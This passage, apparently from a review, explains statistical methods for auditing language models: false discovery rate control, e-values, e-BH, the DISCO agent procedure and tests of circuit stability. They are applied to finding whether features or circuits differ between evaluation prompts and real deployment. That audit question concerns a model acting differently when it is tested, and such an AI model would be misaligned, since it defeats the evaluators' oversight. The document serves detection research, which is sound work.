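The guarantee holds however the features are correlated, even when there are far more features than texts. It does require independent texts, a small *k* and a large sample. Features also cannot be too close to constant, which is a concern for those that rarely fire. It is hard to say how large the sample must be. The proof requires (ln(*pn*))⁵/*n* to approach zero as the sample grows, where *p* is the number of features and *n* the number of texts. In one of Carlson's comparisons, with 4,697 features and 879 texts, this ratio is about 930, so the theorem alone offers little reassurance at that size. Carlson's placebo tests, which look for differences where none should exist, are better evidence.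 In that comparison, they showed no excess of false findings until *k* passed 1,700.

Carlson reanalysed data from three published studies, one of which had two experiments.

| Texts compared | Texts | Features tested | Findings, *k* = 1 | Findings, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of inflation, with or without an expert account beforehand | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Explanations of inflation, after news about inflation or about tourism | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
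| Guesses at why someone joined a campaign, depending on whether they had first read an article | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Work emails, with or without access to ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

Bonferroni found 97 features in the first comparison and the same 3 in the second, so allowing for correlation added little when *k* was 1. Most of the gain came from tolerating up to four false findings.

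The guarantee allows for up to four false findings however long the list is, so it is more useful for longer lists. In the first comparison, a reader can be 95% confident that at least 158 of the 162 findings are real. This is a stronger guarantee than an average false share of 10%. For the campaign data, a reader can be 95% confident only that at least 11 of the 15 findings are real.

With *k* = 5, an audit that finds four or fewer differences gets no useful guarantee, because all of them could be false without violating it. If the features were independent and there were no real differences, the method would report about two features on average, and at least one in about 86% of audits. An auditor who wants to claim that the contexts differ at all would need five or more findings, or would have to set *k* = 1. In the dictionary example, *k* = 5 would find about 68 of the 100 real differences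 and two false ones, which puts it between BH and the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction.

In Carlson's comparisons, the original researchers assigned people to groups at random, so a difference in the texts is an effect of what the people saw or could use. Auditors don't assign prompts at random to be benchmark questions or real conversations, so the same test would show that features fire at different rates on the two sets, but not why. An auditor would also have to treat prompts from one template as a single unit, because the method assumes independent texts.

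The choice of SAE also affects the results. An earlier draft of the paper used a different SAE on the campaign data, with 12,005 features and 1,033 texts, and found 11 features at *k* = 5 instead of 15. In both drafts, most of the findings concerned articles and their contents, which suggests the theme is more stable than the individual features.

### Testing groups of similar features first

Carlson deals with duplicate features after the test. A language model describes each significant feature, and software clusters the descriptions by similarity. In the charts, Carlson shows one feature per cluster and notes how many others resemble it. This makes the results easier to read but does not change the error rate, which is still calculated over individual features, not clusters.

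Feature descriptions are also an unreliable way to find duplicates. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that a description can predict when a feature fires and still fit unrelated features. It recommends testing whether a description distinguishes a feature from its neighbours. An auditor can avoid the problem by grouping features according to how often they fire together.

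If the auditor grouped correlated features before testing, the error rate would apply to groups instead of single features. The auditor would form the groups from all the prompts without using the context labels, then run one test per group, for example on the largest gap within it. With groups of ten, the Bonferroni p-value cut-off would be ten times higher. BH would control the share of reported groups that are false, which is closer to the share of reported concepts that are false. The auditor could also build knockoffs for whole groups. Two duplicates in the same group would then no longer prevent each other's detection, because the null hypothesis would be that the group adds nothing once the other groups are known.

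A significant result for a group shows only that at least one of its features differs. Identifying which features differ requires either a second round of tests with its own correction or a method that controls false discoveries among groups and features at once, such as the p-filter. Enkhbayar suggests selecting groups before features in future work, but no published study appears to have tried this on SAE features.

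## Can auditors add data and hypotheses as results come in?

The methods described so far assume that the auditor fixes the number of prompts and the list of tests before seeing any results, but few audits work that way. An auditor who gets a p-value of 0.13 for an interesting feature will want to run more prompts, and an AI agent exploring a model chooses its next test based on the last one. Ordinary p-values do not allow for either, but e-values, a different measure of evidence, do.

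### Stopping when a result looks significant

Suppose a feature does not differ between the contexts. An auditor tests it on 400 prompts and stops if the p-value is below 0.05, but otherwise adds another 400 and tests all 800. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the chance that at least one of them gives a false positive is about 8%. With ten equally spaced tests, it is about 19%.

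In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated a two-group study with 100 interim looks. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced false positives in 37.6% of studies. With more looks, the rate approaches 100%, because the p-value of a feature that does not differ keeps fluctuating as data accumulate and eventually drops below 0.05.

A corrected scan has the same problem. Even if nothing differs between testing and deployment, BH at 10% can report a difference at any look, so an auditor who adds prompts until it reports one will have more than a 10% chance of a false report overall.

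If the auditor can plan in advance when to check the results, a group-sequential design controls false positives by using a stricter threshold at each check. One standard design for five equally spaced checks uses a p-value threshold of 0.016 each time instead of 0.05. E-values remain valid even if the number of checks isn't planned. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-value procedure produced false positives in 2.2% of studies, below its theoretical limit of 5%.

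### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-value is a nonnegative number *E* whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis.

Statisticians often explain e-values as bets. The auditor starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if it were true. The e-value is the number of dollars the auditor has afterwards. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, so a large profit suggests that it is false. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of ending with 20 dollars or more is at most 5%, because a higher probability would push the average above one dollar. The auditor can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level when the e-value is at least 20.

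Here is an example with 200 pairs of prompts, each consisting of a test version and a deployment version of the same request. A feature fires only on the test version in 12 pairs and only on the deployment version in 5. The auditor skips the other pairs. If the feature does not distinguish the contexts, each of these 17 pairs is like a coin toss. Before each one, the auditor stakes 40% of the current money on the test version, so a win multiplies the money by 1.4 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. These factors average 1, which makes the bet fair. After 12 wins and 5 losses, the auditor has

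$$1.4^{12} \times 0.6^{5} \approx 4.41$$

dollars, well short of 20. The auditor can now run another 200 pairs and continue betting with the 4.41 dollars, with no penalty for having looked. If the second set also split 12 to 5, the total would reach 19.4 dollars.

A running total of this kind is an e-process, a sequence that gives a valid e-value whenever the auditor stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the total ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%, however long the betting goes on. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses the same construction to choose settings for trained AI models, with one e-process per candidate setting. The auditor can change the stake each round but has to choose it before seeing that round's outcome.

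An auditor can multiply e-values only when each new one comes from new data, but can average e-values calculated from the same prompts. To detect a difference in either direction, for instance, the auditor can bet half the dollar on each direction. In the example, the half bet on deployment would have lost nearly all its value, so the first 200 pairs would give an e-value of about 2.2.

### Turning a p-value into an e-value

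Auditors who already have a test that gives p-values can convert them. A common formula is

$$E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}$$

with κ between 0 and 1 and chosen in advance. It averages exactly 1 when *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For κ = 0.5, it becomes *E* = 0.5/√*p*.

Converting a p-value to an e-value weakens the evidence considerably. A p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value of only 2.2, and an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of 0.0006. Several batches of data can make up for this if they agree. Three separate batches with p-values of 0.005 each have e-values of 7.1, which multiply to 354. A single test on all three batches together would have given a p-value of about 0.000004, so the evidence required is still strong, but the auditor could have stopped after any batch.

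### How e-BH works

Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas published the e-BH procedure in 2022. The auditor sorts the *m* e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank *k* at which the e-value is at least

$$\frac{m}{k\,q}$$

where *q* is the chosen FDR. The auditor then reports the features with the *k* largest e-values. This is the same as running BH on the reciprocals of the e-values.

The proof that e-BH controls the FDR is short. If the auditor reports *R* features, each reported feature has an e-value of at least *m*/(*Rq*). Rearranged, this means that 1/*R* is at most *qE*/*m* for every reported feature. The false share is 1/*R* added up over the false findings, so

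$$\frac{V}{R} \;\le\; \sum_{j\ \text{null}} \frac{q\,E_j}{m}$$

where the sum covers every feature that does not differ. Each of those e-values averages at most 1, and there are at most *m* of them, so the right-hand side averages at most *q*. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages however the terms are correlated. The FDR limit therefore holds under any dependence between features, including the negative correlations that can break the theorem for BH.

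With 89 candidate features and an FDR of 5%, a feature that passes alone needs an e-value of 1,780. If six features pass together, each needs about 297. The table shows the p-value each of the six would need under different methods.

| Method | p-value needed for six findings among 89 | Holds under any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| BH | 0.0034 | No |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 0.0007 | Yes |
| Bonferroni | 0.0006 | Yes |
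| e-BH with a well-chosen likelihood ratio | about 0.0004 | Yes |
| e-BH with converted p-values (κ = 0.5) | 0.000003 | Yes |

An e-value is often built directly as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the feature differs by a stated amount, divided by the probability of the same data if it does not differ. The table assumes a normally distributed statistic and the most favourable choice of that amount, so a real audit would usually do worse.

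An auditor with a fixed set of prompts and a p-value for every feature therefore gains nothing by converting the p-values to e-values one by one. Bonferroni would accept p-values about 200 times larger and gives a stronger guarantee. A "boosted" version of e-BH recovers some of the loss by multiplying the e-values by a factor above 1, but the auditor has to know the e-values' distribution when nothing differs. The main reason to use e-BH is that it lets the auditor keep adding data.

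### Stopping all the tests at once

In a scan, the auditor usually stops every test at the same time, for example when the list first reaches 100 features, so the decision to stop depends on the results for all features. An e-process is valid when the auditor decides to stop it using only its own data. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) showed in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* that it is not always valid at a shared stopping time, because results for one feature can reveal future results for another.

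Suppose an auditor runs each batch of prompts through the SAE for layer 3 on Monday and the SAE for layer 6 on Tuesday. Features in the two layers are correlated, so Monday's results partly predict whether the next layer-6 bets will win. If the auditor stops on Monday night whenever those bets look likely to lose, they keep their past winnings and avoid the likely losses, which makes the bets better than fair.

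Wang and colleagues proved that a shared stopping time is safe if, given the current input, the results for all features are independent of everything collected earlier. The features can be correlated with one another in any way. An audit meets this condition if the model stays fixed and the auditor draws every new batch of prompts independently and updates all features together. Spreading prompts from one template over several batches could violate it, because early results would predict later ones. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) also defines all its e-processes on one shared record of past data so that e-BH controls the FDR whenever the researcher stops.

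### E-BH on SAE features

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies e-BH to SAE features. It tests whether a model needs a feature for a task, not whether the feature differs between contexts. For each candidate feature, Khera compares the model's behaviour with and without an ablation, which removes the feature's contribution to the activations, and builds an e-process from these pairs. E-BH addresses a problem Enkhbayar had pointed out, that such interventions show which features matter but don't correct for multiple testing when a researcher tries thousands of them.

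The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At an FDR of 5%, the procedure recovered 6 of 89 candidate features, so each had an e-value of at least 297. Five of them have published interpretations that fit the task. On a synthetic task where the relevant features were known, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs.

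Model-X knockoffs based on a normal distribution recovered none of the 89 features on the same data, but they may not be worse at detecting real features. At an FDR of 5%, knockoff+ returns either no features or at least 20. If Khera used that version at that level and only six features mattered, an empty list was almost inevitable. The original knockoff rule has no such minimum because it does not add 1 to the numerator of its FDR estimate. If Khera used that rule, the empty list would need a different explanation, such as near-duplicate features or the poor fit of a normal distribution to activations that are mostly zero.

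The two methods also test different null hypotheses. The ablations test whether removing a feature changes what the model does, while the other method tests whether the feature's activation adds information. A feature can therefore pass one test and fail the other even when both results are correct.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses related methods for circuits, with confidence intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks them.

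### When an AI agent chooses the hypotheses

An AI agent can also add hypotheses as it goes. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied such agents in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. Their agents look for patterns in a model's outputs, not its internals. In one task, an agent looked for dishes for which a language model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In another, it looked for requests that make an image generator draw cats of a certain colour unusually often.

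The researchers first tried five existing approaches in which an AI agent decides, without a statistical test, what counts as a discovery. The simplest is to ask the model to describe its own behaviour. The most elaborate, the "investigator agent", sends several rounds of queries and keeps a research log.

No list of true behaviours exists for such models, so Madras and colleagues estimated the FDR by retesting every reported behaviour with 100 new queries. If a behaviour is not real, its new p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So about half of the false discoveries should have p-values above 0.5, and doubling the number of such p-values estimates the number of false discoveries.

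Averaged over all tasks, the five approaches had estimated FDRs of roughly 0.4 to 0.95. Individual settings varied more. One approach had an FDR of 0.08 on the recipe task when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the search, but 0.83 when Gemini 3.5 Flash did.

The researchers then added e-BH with a target FDR of 10%. Each agent spent half its queries finding candidate behaviours and the other half testing them on new outputs. This brought the FDR close to the target on average, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same total number of queries. On the image tasks, one combination still had an average FDR of 19%, which the researchers attribute to occasional hypotheses that were not properly testable.

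### Why the number of hypotheses matters

E-BH requires the number of hypotheses *m* to be fixed in advance. The proof divides by *m*, which is valid only if *m* does not depend on the e-values.

Suppose an agent tests behaviours one at a time and stops as soon as e-BH at 5%, using the number tested so far as *m*, would report something. The first behaviour then needs an e-value of 20, the second needs 40 and the thirtieth needs 600. If none of the behaviours is real, a valid e-value can still reach its threshold with a probability of 5% for the first, 2.5% for the second, and so on. Over 30 behaviours, the agent would then have an 18% chance of making a false discovery. The chance exceeds 5% because *m* stays small in exactly those runs where an early e-value is large by luck.

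The simple solution is to declare a maximum number of tests beforehand and use it as *m*. An agent with 900 queries that uses 30 per behaviour can test at most 30 behaviours. But if it tests only 10, each has to meet a significance threshold three times stricter than necessary.

Madras and colleagues designed a method called DISCO to avoid this cost. It repeats four steps until the agent runs out of queries:

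1. The agent proposes a new behaviour or returns to an earlier one.
2. It sends a batch of new queries about that behaviour to the model.
3. A statistical test on the outputs gives a p-value, which the method converts to an e-value and multiplies into the running total for that behaviour.
4. If the total reaches a fixed limit, or the behaviour has had its maximum number of rounds, the method freezes it and allows no more queries about it.

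At the end, DISCO runs e-BH with the number of behaviours the agent actually tested. The experiments allowed at most 50 behaviours and three rounds.

To make this valid, DISCO restricts what the agent can see when it chooses the next behaviour. In the main version, the agent sees only whether each total is below 0.99, between 0.99 and 50, or at least 50, and does not see the exact totals or the model's outputs. Given these categories, the exact e-value of a behaviour that is not real is independent of everything else in the search, including how many behaviours the agent later tests. Simulation can give the average e-value within each category, so *m* no longer has to be fixed.

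If only two categories are used, below the limit and at or above it, the resulting guarantee is

$$\mathrm{FDR} \le q\,A + M H$$

*A* is the largest average e-value, over the permitted numbers of rounds, of an unreal behaviour that stays below the limit. *M* is the maximum number of behaviours, and *H* is the probability that an unreal behaviour reaches the limit. With a limit of 200, three rounds, κ = 0.5 and 30 behaviours, the bound is 5.2% for a target of 5%. With a limit of 50 and κ = 0.2, the bound is 12%, so the method has to run e-BH at a stricter level to compensate.

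The proof also assumes that the p-values have a known distribution when a behaviour is not real, and that the model's response to a query depends only on that query. A fixed model with no memory between conversations satisfies the second assumption.

The table gives averages per run. The three methods that use e-BH, including DISCO, have a target FDR of 10%. The plain investigator agent and the method in the last row have no FDR target. "True" means the behaviour was significant again in the follow-up test.

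| Method | True discoveries, text | Estimated FDR, text | True discoveries, images | Estimated FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Step-by-step search, e-BH with a fixed maximum | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Step-by-step search, each behaviour judged alone | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

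DISCO found about 60% to 70% more true behaviours than the search with a fixed maximum. Its guarantee in these experiments was slightly weaker than the target suggests, because it held only if no unreal behaviour reached the limit of 50. That condition could fail in about 3% of runs on average. If every discovery in those runs were counted as false, the overall limit would be about 13%.

The method in the last row of the table reports a behaviour once its own e-value is high enough, regardless of how many others the agent has tested. Its low estimated FDR in these experiments could mislead someone planning a feature scan, because the method does not guarantee a low FDR. In a simulated search where real patterns were rare, it failed to control the FDR, while DISCO and e-BH with a fixed maximum succeeded. Real differences may also be rare in a feature scan. If 32,668 features do not differ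 and the threshold is an e-value of 10, up to 3,267 of them could pass by chance.

### Feature scans run by agents

No published comparison of testing with deployment appears to have used e-values. An auditor who wants to adapt these methods first has to decide whether the number of tests could grow during the audit. In a scan of a whole dictionary, the number is fixed. The auditor knows that *m* is 32,768, can update every feature's e-value after each batch of prompts, and can apply ordinary e-BH at any time. For a list of 80 features at an FDR of 10%, each feature would need an e-value of at least 4,096.

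The number of hypotheses is not fixed in advance if an agent picks features to investigate, for example by searching their labels for words about exams and then following up related ones. DISCO could fit this case, but its proof relies on new queries for each hypothesis. Auditors of internals normally save activations once, using the same prompts for all features. The results for different features are then correlated, and the categories the agent sees for one feature carry information about the exact e-value of another. To keep the guarantee, the agent would need separate prompts for each feature. Testing 100 features for up to three rounds of 30 prompts each would take up to 9,000 prompts. That many may be easy to generate for test-like contexts but harder to find among real conversations.

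Declaring a maximum number of tests is more practical if prompts are scarce. If the agent explores one set of prompts and tests at most 50 chosen features on new ones, a single finding at an FDR of 10% needs an e-value of at least 500. Between rounds, the agent can read every earlier result, including the texts on which a feature fired, as long as the next round uses new prompts and the agent fixes its bets before seeing those prompts.

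In the main version of DISCO, the agent sees only the three categories, not exact e-values or summaries of the outputs. This restriction may do less harm than it seems. Madras and colleagues also ran a version that showed the agent both, though its guarantee can become useless if an e-value ends up just below the limit. On the text tasks, the agent found 5.3 true behaviours per run with this extra information and 8.9 without it. On the image tasks, the two versions were nearly equal.

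The agents in these experiments also had to choose the statistical test and null hypothesis for each behaviour before generating any queries about it, and could not change them later. The same rule would stop an agent from switching between a feature's average activation and how often it fires. If the agent rewrites a hypothesis after seeing results, the new version must start again with one dollar and count as another test. Madras and colleagues list modifying hypotheses and reusing data as open problems.

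The settings would also need to change, because the term *MH* grows with the number of hypotheses. With the paper's value of 0.00006 for *H*, it would reach about 2 for a whole dictionary of 32,768 features, which makes the guarantee meaningless. The probability that a false difference ever reaches a limit *L* is at most 1/*L*, so keeping *MH* below 1% for that many features would take a limit of about 3.3 million.

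Inaccurate p-values do more harm here than in a single test because the errors multiply across rounds. If chance gaps are 1.2 times as wide as the auditor assumes, the formula 0.5/√*p* averages about 1.54 instead of 1 for a feature that does not differ. The average product is about 3.6 after three rounds and about 75 after ten. An auditor can check for inaccurate p-values in a same-context control by following each feature's e-process over many batches. On average, at most 5% of features should ever reach 20.

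## How are circuits tested?

A scan of features starts from a fixed list, so the auditor knows the number of tests, but there is no such list for circuits. The standard graph of GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, each carrying one component's output to another. Any subset of these edges could be a circuit, and the number of subsets has 9,781 digits. A Bonferroni correction for that many hypotheses would require a p-value with more than 9,700 zeros after the decimal point, which no experiment could produce.

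Most methods for finding circuits build on activation patching. For example, in the task of completing a sentence with the right name, which Khera also used, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one with other names, then copies one edge's activation from one run into the other and measures how much the answer changes. Some methods test edges one at a time and remove those with little effect. Others score all the edges with a faster approximation, average the scores over many prompts and keep the edges that score highest.

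This search is a form of multiple testing. If no edge mattered and the 32,491 scores were normally distributed noise, the 100 highest would still average about three standard errors above zero. A circuit therefore needs to be tested on new prompts, like a top-ranked feature. That counts as one test, however many subgraphs the search covered. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists multiple-testing methods for validating circuits among the work statisticians could still do.

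### Random circuits of the same size

New prompts give an unbiased score, but the auditor also needs to know what score to expect from an arbitrary circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared known circuits with random ones. They built each random circuit by combining random paths from the model's input to its output until it had the required number of edges. They then measured faithfulness, or how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the researcher disables or patches all other edges.

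The null hypothesis was that the known circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a threshold of 0.05, rejecting this hypothesis requires the known circuit to beat at least 96 of them. The test is easy when the random circuits are the same size as the known circuit, and harder when they are larger. Two circuits in GPT-2 Small, one for the name task and one for completing a range of years with a later year, still beat random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. Two circuits in toy models beat random circuits that contained 30% of the edges. The "induction" circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the other predicts variable names in Python documentation.

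Shi and colleagues also designed three stricter tests of whether a circuit is ideal and applied them to these four circuits and two synthetic ones. The synthetic circuits were in models that researchers had compiled from short programs, so the true circuit was known.

| Test | What an ideal circuit does | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Beats the full model about as often as it loses to it | Both synthetic circuits |
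| Independence | Leaves the rest of the model with no information about the task | Both synthetic circuits and induction |
| Minimality | Contains no unnecessary edges | Both synthetic circuits and induction; results for Python documentation conflict |

On the equivalence test, the four discovered circuits outperformed the full model on only 3% to 24% of inputs. To test minimality, the researchers removed one edge at a time and compared the effect with that of removing an edge from a randomly added path, which they assumed to be useless. They could remove about half the edges from the years circuit and about a fifth from the names circuit with little loss of faithfulness. The paper's main results list the Python circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from those in the random paths.

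A circuit passes each of the three strict tests if the test detects no problem, so low power helps it pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure the power of the equivalence and independence tests. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.669, but the dataset had only 40 text sequences. In the minimality test, they applied a Bonferroni correction across edges, which also makes passing easier because it requires stronger evidence against any one edge.

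Random circuits are also limited as a baseline because the researcher optimised the known circuit but not the random ones. The comparison therefore does not show how good a circuit the same search would find in a network that has no real circuit for the task. To learn that, an auditor would have to run the whole search on randomised networks.

### How much does a circuit change with the data?

Even a circuit that passes these tests may be one of many that the search could have returned. Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either:

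$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 75 have an overlap of 75/125, or 0.60.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data change. They created 100 new datasets by randomly drawing prompts with replacement from the original dataset, and searched for a circuit on each. Across three models and three tasks, the average circuit overlap was 0.561. It ranged from 0.33 for the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to 1.00 for verb agreement in GPT-2 Small.

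Some of this instability comes from poor circuits. On the name task, the circuits for the two Llama models disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of prompts. The result for GPT-2 Small is more informative because its circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts, yet their average overlap was just 0.67.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the name task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two methods of scoring edges gave circuits of nine and six edges that shared one edge, an overlap of 0.071. On the year task, changing how the method combined scores and patched activations reduced the overlap to 0.086, or three shared edges out of 35.

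The circuits may still have a stable core. In 330 searches on GPT-2 Small with varying settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

Better scoring can reduce the variation. The usual method scores each edge by moving the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and averaging the edge's influence on the output over the steps. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, weight each step by how much the edge's activation changes during it. Circuits found on separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much with their method as with the usual one. For image models, *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead repeats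 the search with random parts of the data deleted, keeps the components selected often enough, and makes no decision on borderline cases.

### Watching a circuit's score as data come in

Once an auditor has fixed a circuit, its score on new prompts is still only an estimate, and stopping when it looks good causes the same trouble as with p-values. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* addresses this by first defining the quantity that the auditor is estimating. For activation patching, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt but restores the circuit's activations from the clean run. If *g* measures how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one, the recovery is

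$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The target is μ, the average recovery over a stated distribution of prompts and interventions.

The method then gives a confidence sequence, which is a range for μ after every prompt. With 95% probability, all of these ranges contain μ, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval has this guarantee only at a single sample size chosen in advance. In the simpler of two versions, based on an inequality by Hoeffding, the range after *n* prompts extends on either side of the average by

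$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

where δ is the total error probability, here 0.05. The terms δₙ divide it among all possible sample sizes. After 2,000 prompts the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval from the same inequality at a fixed sample size.

The second version runs an e-process against every possible value of μ and keeps each value whose bet has not yet reached 20 dollars. Unlike the simpler version, it can make use of the fact that scores vary little from prompt to prompt. Its margin after 2,000 prompts was only about 0.005. The table shows how many prompts each version needed on the name task in GPT-2 Small, for circuits made of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

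| Circuit | Average recovery | Prompts to show μ ≥ 0.90, Hoeffding | Prompts to show μ ≥ 0.90, betting | Prompts to show μ ≥ 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | More than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | More than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

For the largest circuit, betting needed about 18 times fewer prompts. The reduction was 10-fold to 30-fold across the paper's experiments, which also include simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits.

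Wide margins can make differences between methods look unsupported. Two ways of simplifying the digit network differed by an estimated 0.033. The Hoeffding margin of 0.067 did not rule out a difference of zero, but the betting margin of 0.016, computed from the same data, did. In this case, the lack of support came from the conservative Hoeffding interval. Other differences remained within the margins. When the researcher swapped at most 20% of the digit network's internal values between images, three ways of measuring disagreement gave overlapping ranges, but at 50%, two of them gave clearly different answers, 0.674 and 0.578.

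The guarantee applies to a circuit chosen before the auditor sees the test prompts. To pick the best of *K* candidates on the same prompts, the auditor can divide δ by *K*, as in a Bonferroni correction. With all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small as candidates, this would widen the Hoeffding margin after 2,000 prompts only from 0.070 to 0.078. The guarantee does not cover whether a high recovery is unusual. The GPT-2 results do not include random sets of heads, so they do not show how much three arbitrary heads would recover.

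### Do circuits from two contexts overlap less?

To compare testing with deployment, an auditor could find one circuit in each context and calculate their overlap. But circuits differ even between samples from the same context, so the auditor needs to know how much overlap to expect when the context stays the same. This calls for a version of the same-context control:

1. Choose a behaviour that occurs in both contexts, such as refusing a request, and fix the number of edges in a circuit.
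2. Split each context's prompts into random halves and search for a circuit on each half.
3. Calculate the overlap between the two halves of each context, and average the results for the two contexts.
4. Calculate the overlap between each test half and each deployment half, and average these too.
5. Subtract the overlap across contexts from the overlap within them.

The auditor repeats this for many random splits and averages the gap. The auditor finds each circuit using half the data from one context, because circuits found on more data would be more stable and would make the comparison unfair.

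In an invented example with 200 prompts per context and circuits of 100 edges, the average overlap is 0.60 within a context and 0.58 across contexts. Two circuits from the same context share about 75 edges and two from different contexts share about 73, so changing the context makes little difference beyond the effect of changing the sample. Without the within-context average, a reader might take 0.58 as a sign that the model uses a substantially different circuit in deployment.

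The auditor can test the gap of 0.02 with a permutation test, shuffling the context labels and repeating steps 2 to 5 after each shuffle. If 49 of 199 shuffles give a gap of at least 0.02, the p-value is (49 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 0.25, and the auditor has no good evidence of a difference. The auditor cannot instead treat 1,000 random splits as 1,000 observations, because they all reuse the same 400 prompts.

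Repeating the search after each shuffle can take little compute if the search averages a separate score for each prompt and edge. With 400 prompts and 32,491 edges, the auditor saves about 13 million scores once and averages them again after each shuffle. A search that removes edges one at a time has to start over for each half of every shuffle.

Unstable circuits make the test weak. If the shuffled gaps have a standard deviation of 0.03, the real gap has to be about 0.05 to be significant at the 0.05 level. The overlap across contexts would then have to fall to about 0.55.

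A significant gap can also come from noise rather than a different mechanism. If edge scores are noisier in deployment, where requests are more varied, the search will select some edges less reliably there. This can lower the overlap across contexts even if every edge has the same average importance in both.

Differences between prompt templates are a larger problem. In GPT-2 Small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates for verb agreement whose circuits overlapped strongly within each group but hardly at all between groups. If benchmark prompts used one group and deployment prompts the other, the test would show a large gap even though the task was the same. An auditor can reduce this risk by using the same template for the test and deployment versions of each request, and shuffling the two labels within each pair.

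Each behaviour, circuit size and search method the auditor tries adds a test to the family. No published study appears to have run this overlap test on evaluation and deployment prompts.

### Different edges, same computation

Low overlap does not prove that the model computes its answer differently. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for a second circuit for the name task in GPT-2 while penalising the reuse of edges from the first. The two had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Each circuit on its own still chose the right name every time.

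An auditor who finds a significant gap therefore needs a transfer test, which runs each context's circuit on the other context's prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran this test on a copying task with common and rare words. The researchers divided words into four bands by frequency, added a mixed control group, and searched for a circuit three times per group in each of five Pythia models, giving 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger. But the edges specific to one band also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

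The study also checked whether its tests could detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, they confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components, and their search and transfer tests then detected the difference. In the main experiment, the transfer test had 80% power to detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller advantages.

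The result of a transfer test depends on which connections the auditor leaves active. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the search rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. An auditor who did the same could conclude that a circuit works in both contexts when much of its apparent accuracy comes from the rejected connections.

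## Does a significant difference show that the model treats deployment differently?

If an audit has valid p-values, a correction that covers every test, and a same-context control that finds nothing, then all but a small share of the features it reports do differ between the two sets of prompts. This does not yet show that the model treats deployment differently. The features may respond to topic, length or format instead of context, and the model may not use them when it produces its answer. Correcting for multiple tests cannot solve either problem, because both can arise even when every reported difference is real.

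### More prompts make almost everything significant

Benchmark questions and everyday conversations differ in length, layout, subject and tool use, and most features probably respond at least slightly to one of these. If so, the null hypothesis of exactly zero difference is false for most features in the dictionary, and the number of significant features depends mainly on the number of prompts.

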